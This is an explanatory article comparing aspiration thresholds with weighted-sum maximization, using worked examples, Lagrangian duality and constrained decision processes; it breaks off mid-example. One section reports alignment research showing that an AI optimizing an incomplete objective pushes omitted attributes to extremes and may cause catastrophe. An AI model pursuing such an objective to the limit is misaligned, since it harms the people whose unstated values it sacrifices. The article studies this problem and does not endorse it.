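# Aspiration Thresholds for Each Desire Versus Maximizing a Combined Score

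## How does requiring enough of each desire differ from maximizing a total?

Most agents, such as people or firms, want several things that compete with one another. An hour at work, for example, is an hour away from friends. One rule for choosing among options scores how well each option satisfies each desire, adds the scores weighted by how much each desire matters, and picks the option with the largest total. Another rule sets a minimum for each desire and accepts an option only if it reaches every minimum. Herbert Simon gave this second rule its classic statement in 1955. It is usually called "satisficing", a name he coined by blending "satisfy" and "suffice".

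The second rule is attractive mainly because it seems to guard against extreme trade-offs, in which an agent gives up all or nearly all of one desire for a small gain in another. Whether it does depends on how the agent uses its minimums, and writers have used "satisficing" to mean several different things.

### Payoff vectors, weights and thresholds

Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between friendship and income. The level of friendship equals the hours spent with friends, and the level of income equals 1.1 times the hours spent working. If the agent spends six hours with friends and four working, the level of friendship is 6 and the level of income is 4.4. An option's payoff vector lists the level it gives each desire, so the vector for this option is (6, 4.4).

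The payoff levels alone don't determine whether (6, 4.4) is better than (4, 6.6), but they are enough for some comparisons. If the agent spent six hours with friends, three at work and one idle, it would get (6, 3.3), which is worse than (6, 4.4) for income and no better for friendship. An option is Pareto-optimal, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, when no other available option satisfies one desire more without satisfying another less. Every split that uses all 10 hours is Pareto-optimal, from (0, 11) to (10, 0), so the criterion rules out only wasting time here.

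Engineers run into the same difficulty when they design something to meet conflicting criteria. They can compute the whole set of Pareto-optimal designs, the "Pareto front", but as *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) points out, the front only describes the possible compromises. Somebody still has to supply a rule for picking one design. The weighted sum is among the most common. It multiplies each desire's level by a number, the weight, and adds the results into a combined score:

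score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where v₁ is the level of the first desire, w₁ is its weight, and so on. A sum agent picks the option with the highest score.

If friendship and income each have a weight of 1, an agent that spends f of its 10 hours with friends and the rest earning income scores f + 1.1(10 − f) = 11 − 0.1f. Each hour with friends lowers the score by 0.1, so the sum agent spends no time with friends and chooses (0, 11). Spending all 10 hours with friends would have scored 10, only about 9% less.

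A threshold agent instead has a minimum level, or threshold, for each desire (Simon's term is "aspiration level"), and it accepts any option in which every desire reaches its threshold. If both thresholds are 4, friendship requires at least 4 hours, and income requires at least 4 ÷ 1.1, or about 3.64, hours of work, which leaves at most 6.36 hours for friends. The agent accepts any split with between 4 and 6.36 hours for friends, and the rule doesn't rank these splits. These thresholds are feasible, meaning that at least one available option meets them together. Thresholds of 6 and 6 would not be feasible, because reaching 6 in income takes about 5.45 hours of work, which leaves only about 4.55 hours for friends.

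The threshold agent rejects (0, 11), and no amount of extra income would change that. This can look odd near the boundary, where the agent also rejects spending 3.9 hours with friends, which gives (3.9, 6.71), even though the total of 10.61 is higher than that of any split it accepts.

### Simon's argument from missing weights

Simon's case for requiring enough of each desire starts from what a chooser can be expected to know. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wanted to replace the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon complained that the classical theory "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples," because it requires such a person to be able to say of any two outcomes which is better, or that they are equally good.

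Simon gives the example of someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige. If one job pays more and the other is somewhere sunnier, the person needs to know how much salary a better climate is worth to add up a total for each, and the same goes for pleasantness and prestige. Economists usually handle this by drawing indifference curves, which join the combinations a person finds equally good. Simon objected that drawing the curves requires already knowing these trade-offs. He argued that an actual chooser does not in general have "a set of weights for comparing the components" of a payoff.

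In Simon's account, the chooser can call a payoff satisfactory when each component reaches its own threshold. Simon calls the resulting procedure Rule E. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024), a retrospective on his 1955 paper, puts the rule in tidier notation. Let V(s) be the payoff vector of an outcome s, and let k be the list of thresholds. The outcome is satisfactory if Vᵢ(s) ≥ kᵢ for every component i. The chooser first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then for an option whose possible outcomes all lie inside that set.

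The second step matters when an option has more than one possible outcome, because a single outcome that falls short on a single component disqualifies the option. If every option has one certain outcome, as in the 10-hour example, Rule E works the same way as the threshold agent. Simon applied the same rule to groups, with one component for each member's payoff, so an option passes only if everyone in the group gets enough.

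Several options may pass Rule E, or none may. Simon's remedy was to let the thresholds change with experience, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are not.

He also compared the procedure with linear programming, a method for planning within limits expressed as linear inequalities. Its practitioners distinguish between finding a feasible plan and finding the optimal one. Simon's example is a plan for mobilizing an economy with a given work force and steel-making capacity. A plan is feasible if it needs no more of either than the economy has, and the optimal plan is the feasible one with the highest payoff. If the planners require only that the payoff exceed some amount, that requirement becomes one more inequality, and once a plan satisfies all the inequalities, they don't need to ask whether a better one exists.

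Thresholds for several desires give one such inequality per desire. The running example has two, f ≥ 4 and 1.1(10 − f) ≥ 4, which can be solved with simple arithmetic and without computing a total. The agent doesn't need a precise scale for friendship, only a way to tell whether an option meets the threshold. An agent that maximizes the sum needs much more, because it has to specify how large a gain in one desire makes up for a given loss in another.

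Simon said that the shortcut is good enough for practical purposes, but only if the required payoff can be set "reasonably". That is a big condition, because a person who cannot say how much salary a little prestige is worth may find it just as hard to say how much prestige is enough. Simon's argument shows that thresholds require less information than weights do, but not that people have that information.

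The 1955 paper offers little evidence beyond common observation that the weights are missing. Simon acknowledged this, describing his method as "casual empiricism". In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he traced the idea to a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds jointly. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree about the program's aims, yet they constantly quarreled over how to divide the money between physical maintenance and play supervision. According to Simon's economics textbooks, they should have moved money from one activity to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both. He concluded that they couldn't, because nobody could measure what a dollar achieved in either activity and the two men had incompatible ideas of what a playground was. One saw it as a green oasis in a gray city,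 and the other as a place where children played under adult guidance.

This case only partly supports the point about weights. Much of the trouble came from not knowing what the money would do, and such ignorance about payoffs would hamper any rule, including one based on thresholds. The disagreement was also between two people, whereas the job-seeker's difficulty is within one person.

### The agent that meets its thresholds and keeps going

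A threshold agent has no reason to prefer one acceptable option to another, but many agents called satisficing do. A constrained maximizer, for example, first discards every option that misses a threshold, then maximizes something among those that remain. If the thresholds are 4 and it maximizes the equal-weight sum, it chooses (4, 6.6), which gives friendship only its minimum. The total is 10.6, so the thresholds reduce the total by 0.4 compared with the sum agent's 11.

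| Agent | What it needs to know | What it chooses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum agent | Weights | (0, 11) | 11 |
| Threshold agent | Thresholds | Anything from (4, 6.6) to (6.36, 4) | 10.36 to 10.6 |
| Constrained maximizer of the sum | Thresholds and weights | (4, 6.6) | 10.6 |

The diet problem is a standard example of constrained maximization. The task is to find the cheapest diet that supplies at least a set amount of certain proteins, vitamins and minerals and keeps calories within bounds. Simon used this problem to illustrate classical optimization in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. He wrote that there is only one rational solution, given the prices and the bounds.

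Later authors have used Simon's term "satisficing" more loosely. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a method for steering a language model's answers. It maximizes one objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. The paper calls this satisficing and credits Simon with the view that people optimize their primary objectives while making sure that the rest are acceptable. Simon did propose thresholds, but he was trying to do without maximizing.

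The word "satisficing" has another use in engineering. *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) describes formulas that score an option mainly by whichever objective is farthest from its desired level. It notes a "satisficing interpretation" that treats those desired levels as satisfactory targets. An agent using such a formula has aspiration levels but still picks the option with the best score.

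The difference between the threshold agent and the constrained maximizer matters for Simon's argument because, if people lack weights, they cannot maximize a weighted sum even among the acceptable options. Simon's job-seeker therefore cannot use the rule in the last row of the table. A constrained maximizer can avoid the need for weights by maximizing a single desire, much as the diet problem minimizes only cost, but the result then depends heavily on which desire it picks. An agent that maximizes income while keeping friendship at 4 or more ends up at (4, 6.6). One that maximizes friendship while keeping income at 4 or more ends up at (6.36, 4), the opposite end of the acceptable range.

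The threshold agent also has a weakness, because an option can meet every threshold without being Pareto-optimal. Suppose idleness is allowed, and the agent considers spending four hours with friends, four at work and two doing nothing, which gives (4, 4.4). Both desires reach their thresholds, so the agent accepts, even though spending the idle hours with friends would give (6, 4.4) with no loss of income. A constrained maximizer of the sum would never leave those two hours unused.

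### Saving search and setting a standard

So far, all the options have been given in advance, which Simon considered unusual. In his Nobel lecture, he introduced satisficing as a rule for ending a search. The agent has some idea of how good an alternative it ought to find, and it stops looking when it finds one that good. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than 60 years of research, likewise defines it as searching for an alternative that meets an aspiration level, without optimizing.

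Simon's example from 1955 is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. A seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both exceed that price. Simon's first reply to this objection is that the seller may never face that choice, because offers can arrive one at a time and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

In an appendix he works out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows how likely offers of each size are on each future day. On any day, it equals the average price the seller can expect from refusing that day's offers and acting optimally afterward. The threshold here is a way to maximize the expected price. A seller without that knowledge has to start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in.

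Chess shows how much effort such a rule can save. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player. By looking for a line that led to a clearly winning position, rather than the best line, he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them.

Setting a threshold for each desire does not imply that a person should be content with $16,000 when $25,000 is available. Simon (1996) wrote in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that the satisficer accepts what is good enough "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice." In his Nobel lecture, he also counted finding the exact optimum of a simplified model as a way to satisfice. By that definition, a manager who maximizes a crude weighted sum is satisficing too, so the term does not distinguish requiring enough of each desire from maximizing a total.

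A threshold can also serve as a standard for the outcome itself. An agent can see every option without searching and still hold that anything which reaches all the thresholds is good enough. The 10-hour agent, for example, already knows every split, so it has no search to cut short, and the arithmetic is trivial. If it settles on (6, 4.4), limited computing power cannot be the reason. It could still settle there because it lacks weights, since seeing all the options doesn't tell it what an hour of friendship is worth in income. But if an agent has the weights and still turns down (0, 11), nothing Simon said about search justifies that choice.

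## Why does maximizing a sum lead to extreme trade-offs, and when does it not?

In the 10-hour example, a sum agent that gives friendship and income the same weight spends no time with friends. But an agent can add up its desires and still split its day almost evenly, so the extreme split must have a more specific cause. The agent may value each additional amount of friendship or income at a fixed rate, however much it already has. A balanced option may satisfy each desire too little to outscore the extreme alternatives. Or the score may leave out a desire.

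### Fixed weights and sudden switches

Keep the weight of income at 1 and let w be the weight of friendship. A split with f hours for friends then scores

wf + 1.1(10 − f) = 11 + (w − 1.1)f.

If w is below 1.1, every hour with friends lowers the score, and the agent chooses (0, 11). If w is above 1.1, every hour with friends raises it, and the agent chooses (10, 0). At exactly 1.1, all splits score 11, so the agent is indifferent between them.

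Someone who wants a roughly even split therefore can't get one by adjusting the weight. Raising it from 0 to 1.09 changes nothing, and raising it from 1.09 to 1.11 moves all 10 hours from work to friends.

This happens because a linear score counts every unit of a desire equally. The tenth hour with friends adds as much as the first hour with friends, and the same is true of work, so whichever activity is the better use of the first hour is also the better use of the last. More desires make the result more lopsided. If five activities compete for the 10 hours and each has a constant return, the agent gives all its time to the one with the highest weighted return and none to the other four.

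If a unit of friendship really is worth a unit of income at every level, then (0, 11) is the best split and the agent hasn't made a mistake. It looks wrong because few people value friendship that way. Most would give up an hour with friends more readily if they had nine such hours than if they had one. The choice also makes little difference to the agent's score. At a weight of 1.09, moving from (0, 11) to (10, 0) would lower the score only from 11 to 10.9.

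A linear score can pick a balanced option if the trade-off between the desires is curved. Suppose a mixed day keeps the agent fresh and adds f(10 − f)/100 to its income, so that an even split earns 5.75 instead of 5.5. The score becomes 11 + (w − 1)f − f²/100, which peaks at f = 50(w − 1) for weights between 1 and 1.2. With a weight of 1.1, the agent now spends five hours with friends. Every split has a weight that selects it, but the weights for all the mixed splits lie between 1 and 1.2, so an agent that tried 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 would find only the two corners.

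Engineers meet this problem when they try to map a Pareto front by optimizing a weighted sum repeatedly with different weights. Das and Dennis (1997) explain in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* that evenly spaced weights often produce unevenly spaced designs, even on a front with a favorable shape, because the weight that selects a point depends on the slope of the front there. In the mixed-day example, each extra hour with friends reduces income by between 1 and 1.2 units, so the useful weights fall in the same narrow range.

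*Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers often make the reward a weighted sum of several objectives. In their work on programs that should avoid harmful side effects, the researchers found that a single-reward program was, on some problems, much harder and slower to tune for safe behavior than one that kept the objectives separate.

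### Balanced options that no weights select

Sometimes the right weight does not exist. Suppose an agent can choose only among (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), all of which are Pareto-optimal. Let the weights be a and b, both nonnegative and not both zero.

- (4, 4) scores 4(a + b).
- The other two score 10a and 10b, and the larger of these is at least their average, 5(a + b).

So (4, 4) always loses. A threshold agent that requires 3 of each desire would accept it and reject the other two.

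On a graph with one desire on each axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximizing the sum means sliding this line outward to the last option it touches. Because (4, 4) lies below the line joining (10, 0) and (0, 10), the sliding line always passes it before reaching at least one of those two options. If the balanced option were (6, 6), it would lie above the line joining the other two and would win whenever each desire had between 40% and 60% of the total weight.

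Das and Dennis give a geometrical argument for the general case. Weighted sums can reach every part of a Pareto front only if the front is convex, which means that it bulges outward when higher values are better. *Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design* says that the failure of weighted sums on other fronts has long been known. *Multiobjective Optimization*, a textbook chapter, uses the sliding line to show which parts of a front they can reach.

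*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example of a robot taxi that starts in neighborhood A with three time intervals left before it must recharge. The taxi can serve three rides in A, for a payoff of (3, 0), drive to neighborhood B and serve two rides there, for (0, 2), or serve one ride in each neighborhood, for (1, 1). Suppose a weighted sum gives each ride in A a nonnegative weight a and each ride in B a nonnegative weight b. The last option then scores a + b, which is at least as much as (3, 0) scores only if b is at least 2a, and at least as much as (0, 2) scores only if a is at least b. Both conditions hold only if both weights are zero.

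Peng and colleagues suggest maximizing Nash social welfare, the geometric mean of the payoffs, to make the taxi choose the balanced route. For two payoffs, this is the square root of their product. It equals 1 for the balanced route and 0 for the other two, because the product is zero if either payoff is zero.

The gap can matter less when the agent chooses many times instead of once. If the taxi could alternate between (3, 0) and (0, 2) each shift, it would average (1.5, 1), which is better than (1, 1) for A and no worse for B. An owner who cared only about long-run averages would therefore lose nothing by never using the balanced route, but one who wanted both neighborhoods to get a ride on every shift would still need it.

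### Desires missing from the score

Suppose the 10-hour agent also cares about exercise, but its score counts only friendship and income. Any hour spent exercising could instead raise one of those two, so the agent never exercises.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described this danger in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on artificial intelligence. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system can affect, he wrote, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The outcome may be very bad if somebody cares about one of those variables.

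Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this idea into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The person can change the world only through a robot and gives it an objective that covers some but not all of the attributes. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that increases with every attribute, so at the limit, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The robot keeps changing the world until its objective approaches its highest possible value.

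The theorem holds for any continuous objective that increases with each attribute it includes. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed capacity to raise an included attribute. This would increase the objective, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result alone doesn't make the final state bad for the person, since an attribute's minimum might be quite tolerable. Their second theorem guarantees serious harm if, roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, optimizing an incomplete objective will eventually push the person's true utility below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The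 condition is more likely to hold when, as each attribute increases, further increases matter less to the person or become harder to achieve.

In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they give the system an objective that counts only the first two. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. In the simulation, the designers' true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two attributes the objective includes.

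If no attribute can fall below zero, maximizing the incomplete objective gives about 7.07 to each included attribute and nothing to the other two, for a true total of about 14.1. Maximizing the full sum would give 5 to each attribute, for a total of 20. The full sum is linear, but maximizing it produces an even result because the limit on the squares makes the front bulge outward.

The theorems make the strong assumption that every attribute competes with the others. If exercise helped the agent to earn more per hour, an agent that cared only about income would still exercise. The theorems also assume that nobody revises the objective and that the robot pursues it to the limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, though they admit that this is hard to enforce without a full list of the attributes.

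*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most published cases of systems exploiting flaws in their objectives have been benign, and that it is unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. But the paper proves that, under its own conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe.

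An agent can leave out a desire whether or not it adds its desires together. The first theorem also applies to an agent that multiplies them, and a list of thresholds can leave out exercise too.

### Adding desires with diminishing returns

An agent can keep the sum and change what goes into it. Suppose it adds the square roots of the two levels, so that its score is

√f + √(1.1(10 − f)).

At the best split, a little more time with friends adds exactly as much as it costs in income:

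1/(2√f) = √1.1 / (2√(10 − f)).

Squaring both sides gives 10 − f = 1.1f, so f = 10/2.1, or about 4.76 hours. The agent chooses about (4.76, 5.76) without any thresholds. This split scores 4.58, compared with 3.32 for (0, 11) and 3.16 for (10, 0).

The square root rises steeply near zero and then flattens. If the agent starts from (0, 11) and moves one hour from work to friends, friendship's score rises by 1 and income's falls by only about 0.17. The sudden switch also disappears, since raising the weight of friendship from 1.09 to 1.11 now increases the time with friends only from about 5.19 hours to 5.28.

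Taking square roots also makes the balanced options score highest. The option (4, 4) scores 4, while its two rivals each score 3.16. The taxi's (1, 1) scores 2, ahead of 1.73 for (3, 0) and 1.41 for (0, 2). So both the jump between corners and the neglect of balanced options come from linear scoring, and the agent can avoid them while still maximizing a sum.

Whether a curved score favors balance depends on the curve. If the balanced option were (2, 2) instead of (4, 4), the square-root agent would reject it, because it scores only 2.83. An agent that maximized the product of the levels would still choose it. *Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design* (2005) points to results in optimization that relate the curvature of a score to the Pareto-optimal points it can capture. Curving the score the other way favors extremes. An agent that adds the squares of its levels gives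 (0, 11) a score of 121 and an even split only 55.25.

Diminishing returns don't guarantee a decent minimum either. If friendship's weight falls to 0.1, the square-root agent spends about five minutes of its 10 hours with friends. Even with equal weights, it would spend only six minutes with friends if its wage were 99 units of income an hour instead of 1.1. The agent that maximizes the product would still spend five hours with friends, whatever the wage. Simon's job-seeker, who couldn't say how much salary a better climate is worth, would now have to choose a curve for each desire as well as a weight.

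Maximizing a score that includes everything that matters can still lead to a bad outcome if the score trades those things off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that care about all the same attributes as people but trade them off at different rates. It proves that if the attributes' possible levels are bounded, every Pareto-optimal combination maximizes some score that increases with every attribute. In the paper's example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. Some score that rewards both is highest when the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The proof shows that such scores exist, but not how often an agent would end up with one.

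Some decision theorists argue that a rational agent has to maximize a sum of some kind, but even if they are right, the sum need not be linear in the levels. Whatever the curve, adding scores means that a large enough gain in one desire's score makes up for a loss in another's. The square-root agent would prefer (0, 21) to (4, 6.6), giving up all its friendship to more than triple its income. This trade is less extreme than the linear agent's, which would give up the same four units of friendship for anything more than four units of income. A threshold agent that requires 4 of friendship would refuse the trade however much income it gained. So would an agent that scores each level v as v/(1 + v) and adds the results, because (4, 6.6) then scores about 1.67 and income alone can't score more than 1.

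## Is a threshold just a hidden weight?

An agent that maximizes a score while requiring at least 4 units of friendship often makes the same choice as an agent that maximizes a weighted sum and gives friendship a larger weight. Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for maximizing under constraints, can find that weight. But thresholds are more than another way of writing a sum, because the equivalent weight changes with what else the agent could do with its time, and some thresholds have no equivalent weight.

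### Turning thresholds into weights

A constrained maximizer looks for the option x with the highest score S(x) among those that meet all the thresholds. If vᵢ(x) is the level that x gives desire i, and kᵢ is the threshold for that desire, the problem is to

maximize S(x) subject to vᵢ(x) ≥ kᵢ for every desire i.

The Lagrangian drops the thresholds as requirements and moves them into the score:

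L(x, λ) = S(x) + λ₁(v₁(x) − k₁) + … + λₙ(vₙ(x) − kₙ).

Each multiplier λᵢ is zero or more. An option loses λᵢ for every unit desire i falls below its threshold and gains λᵢ for every unit above it. If S is a weighted sum, the weight of desire i rises from wᵢ to wᵢ + λᵢ. The remaining terms, −λᵢkᵢ, are the same for every option, so they don't affect the choice. Maximizing L therefore means maximizing a weighted sum with no thresholds, and wᵢ + λᵢ is the hidden weight.

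If an option meets all the thresholds, its L is at least as high as its score, because every added term is zero or positive. So for any multipliers, the highest L among all options, acceptable or not, is a ceiling on the best acceptable score. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* calls this weak duality, and it holds for every problem of this kind. The lowest ceiling that any set of multipliers gives is the dual value, and the difference between it and the best acceptable score is the duality gap.

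When the gap is zero, a short argument connects the two problems. Let x* be the best acceptable option and λ* the multipliers that give the lowest ceiling. Then

S(x*) = the highest value of L(x, λ*) ≥ L(x*, λ*) ≥ S(x*).

The first and last terms are equal, so every term between them must have the same value. Therefore x* maximizes L, and an agent with the hidden weights would find no better option. If the options vary smoothly and x* isn't at the edge of their range, the slope of L at x* must be zero, a condition called stationarity.

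The added terms at x* must also come to zero. Since none of them is negative, each one is zero on its own:

λᵢ*(vᵢ(x*) − kᵢ) = 0.

By complementary slackness, a threshold that the agent exceeds gets a multiplier of 0, so only a desire exactly at its threshold can have a positive multiplier.

The multiplier is also the rate at which the best achievable score would rise if the agent lowered the threshold slightly. Economists call it a shadow price, because a firm short of some raw material would pay up to that much per unit for a little more of it.

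All of this requires a chooser who maximizes a score subject to thresholds, so only that chooser's thresholds can hide weights. Simon's chooser has no score to maximize and accepts anything that reaches the thresholds. Setting S to zero turns this chooser's problem into a Lagrangian problem, but then lowering a threshold can't raise the score, and every multiplier can be zero, so the resulting weights don't rank anything.

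### A threshold that a weight can replace

The square-root agent, which maximizes √friendship + √income, spends about 4.76 of its 10 hours with friends when it has no thresholds. A friendship threshold of 4 would have a multiplier of 0, because the agent already exceeds it. A threshold of 6 changes the choice to (6, 4.4). The score falls steadily beyond 4.76 hours, so the best acceptable split is the one that just meets the threshold.

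At that split, more time with friends raises √friendship at a rate of 1/(2√6), or about 0.204 per hour. It lowers √income at a rate of 1.1/(2√4.4), or about 0.262 per hour. The two cancel if friendship's term has a weight of 0.262/0.204, which is about 1.28. So (6, 4.4) also maximizes

1.28√friendship + √income

without any threshold. No other split does as well, because both square roots flatten as they grow, which makes the total rise until six hours and fall afterward. The exact weight is √1.65. An agent that rounded it down to 1.28 would spend 5.98 hours with friends and narrowly miss the threshold.

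Of the 1.28, 1 comes from the original score and 0.28 comes from the threshold. The 0.28 is the multiplier if the agent states its threshold as √friendship ≥ √6. If the agent states the threshold in plain units of friendship, the multiplier is 0.262 − 0.204, or about 0.058. Lowering the threshold from 6 to 5.9 should therefore raise the best score by about 0.0058, and the actual gain is 0.0056.

The multiplier is less accurate for large changes. Removing the threshold altogether raises the score by only 0.035, about half of what a multiplier of 0.058 per unit predicts, because the multiplier falls to zero as the agent approaches 4.76 hours. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove that when the duality gap is zero, loosening a threshold never raises the score by more than the multiplier predicts, and tightening it never lowers the score by less.

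The gap is usually zero in convex problems. For a constrained maximizer, convexity roughly means that each further unit of a desire's satisfaction is worth no more than the last, and that the agent can choose anything between two available options. Slater's condition, the usual guarantee of a zero gap, also requires an option that exceeds every threshold, though meeting a threshold is enough if it is linear. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves a version of the result that covers the square-root agent. In a convex problem, the constrained optimum also optimizes the weighted sum whose weights equal the multipliers, and the weighted sum has no other optimum if the objective is strictly curved.

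### A weight that changes with circumstances

The linear agent adds friendship and income with equal weights. Give it a single threshold, 4 units of friendship, and suppose that an hour with friends produces e units of friendship instead of always producing 1. If it spends f hours with friends, the Lagrangian is

L = ef + 1.1(10 − f) + λ(ef − 4).

Moving an hour from work to friends changes L by e(1 + λ) − 1.1. This change is zero when friendship's total weight, 1 + λ, equals 1.1/e.

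| Friendship per hour (e) | Hours needed to reach 4 | Total weight that matches the threshold | Hours chosen at a fixed weight of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2.75 | 0 |

The agent's threshold is the same in every row, so the rising weight doesn't mean the agent cares more about friendship. The weight, 1.1/e, is the income the agent gives up for one more unit of friendship, so it would also double if the wage doubled. In the last row, reaching the threshold takes the whole day and leaves no income, and any weight above 2.75 would lead to the same split. If e were above 1.1, the agent would spend all its time with friends even without the threshold, so the multiplier would be 0 and the total weight 1.

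As friendship becomes harder to produce, the agent with the threshold spends more time on it, while the agent with the fixed weight of 1.5 gives it up. No fixed weight can reproduce the threshold agent's choices in all three rows. An agent with a weight of 3 would keep friendship at 4 or more in every row, but it would also spend the whole day with friends when four hours were enough.

Curved scores reduce this contrast but don't remove it. Suppose e falls from 1 to 0.8 for the square-root agent with a threshold of 6. The agent now needs 7.5 hours with friends to meet the threshold, and the matching weight rises from 1.28 to 2.03. With the old weight and no threshold, it would spend only about 5.45 hours with friends, and friendship would fall to 4.36.

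Multipliers on ordinary resource limits behave the same way. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* considers how to divide a fixed quantity b among several uses to maximize the sum of wᵢ log xᵢ, where xᵢ is the amount that goes to use i. Each use gets a share proportional to its weight, and the multiplier equals the sum of the weights divided by b. Halving b therefore doubles the multiplier, even though the weights haven't changed.

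The matching weight is hard to know in advance. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the right weights for a program that learns by trial and error depend on how its environment responds to its actions, which the program doesn't know at the start. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to have at least half its parameters set to zero. Finding a suitable fixed weight by repeatedly narrowing the range took seven full training runs. They add that a weight that works for one task may fail on another, whereas "at least half" means the same thing for every task.

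In *Data-driven Dynamic Multi-objective Optimal Control*, Mazouchi, Yang and Modares (2020) argue, much as Simon did, that prior knowledge is much easier to express as aspirations than as weights. Like him, they offer little evidence that people find it easier. Their controller optimizes one objective while holding another to an aspiration level, and the multiplier on that constraint is the rate at which one objective worsens as the other improves. A driver may know what speed is unsafe without knowing how much safety a minute is worth, but may know neither a threshold nor a weight for comfort.

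A stated threshold also makes backsliding easier to see. Ramirez and colleagues observe that anyone who lowers a required level visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a weight can have the same effect but look like technical tuning. So even when a threshold and a weight lead to the same choice, it may be easier to hold someone to the threshold.

### The right weight can leave a tie

At the matching weight of 1.1 in the first row of the table, every split scores 11, so an agent that only maximizes the re-weighted sum could choose any of them. It could spend four hours with friends, as the constrained maximizer does, or none.

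The duality gap is still zero. Subtracting the constant λk = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 from 11 gives 10.6, the total for (4, 6.6). The multiplier gives the correct best total but does not determine which split achieves it.

Ties like this are common when an agent makes a series of decisions. In a Markov decision process, each action the agent takes in a state earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. A policy specifies what to do in each state, possibly at random. A constrained Markov decision process has several kinds of reward, and the agent maximizes the expected total of one while keeping the expected totals of the others at or above set levels. These levels are expectation thresholds, because only the average over possible outcomes has to reach them.

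*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with two states, Left and Right. An agent in Right can only stay there, which earns 1 of each reward. An agent in Left can stay and earn nothing, or move to Right and earn 1 of the first reward and −1 of the second. For simplicity, only the first step counts. The goal is to maximize the first reward while keeping the average of the second at or above 0.

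Suppose the agent starts in Left with a probability of 80%.

- If it always moves, the first reward averages 1, but the second averages −0.6 and misses the threshold.
- If it always stays, both average 0.2.
- If it stays with a probability of 75% and otherwise moves, the first averages 0.4 and the second exactly 0.

The last policy is the best, and it has to randomize. The multiplier is 1, since moving from Left then earns 1 − 1 = 0 in total, the same as staying, but every policy then has an average total of 0.4. With a multiplier slightly below 1, the agent would always move and miss the threshold, and with one slightly above 1, it would always stay and lose half of the first reward. If the chance of starting in Left were 60%, the multiplier would still be 1, but the best policy would stay only one time in three. The weight is the same in both cases, so it can't determine the policy on its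 own.

Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multipliers solve the problem "the scalarization fallacy." An ordinary decision process with one reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. If all such non-random policies are suboptimal under the thresholds, the weighted reward must have several maxima, some of which are wrong. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice can expect the same winnings whatever she does, but only the equal mix protects her if Bob changes his strategy. Similarly, the agent needs a policy that would still work if the multipliers changed.

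Szepesvári notes that some optimal policy randomizes in no more states than there are thresholds, but finding that policy is hard. According to Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, recovering a policy from the optimal multipliers is generally no easier than solving the original problem. One remedy is to add a curved term to the Lagrangian so that it has a single maximum, but this slightly changes the problem.

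### When no weight will do

In some problems, no positive weights make the right option even tie for the highest weighted sum. Suppose the earlier agent, which can choose only (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4), maximizes the first desire and requires at least 4 of the second. It has to reject (10, 0), and it chooses (4, 4) over (0, 10) because (4, 4) is better for the first desire.

With a multiplier λ on the threshold, the three options have these values:

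- (10, 0) has L = 10 − 4λ.
- (0, 10) has L = 6λ.
- (4, 4) has L = 4.

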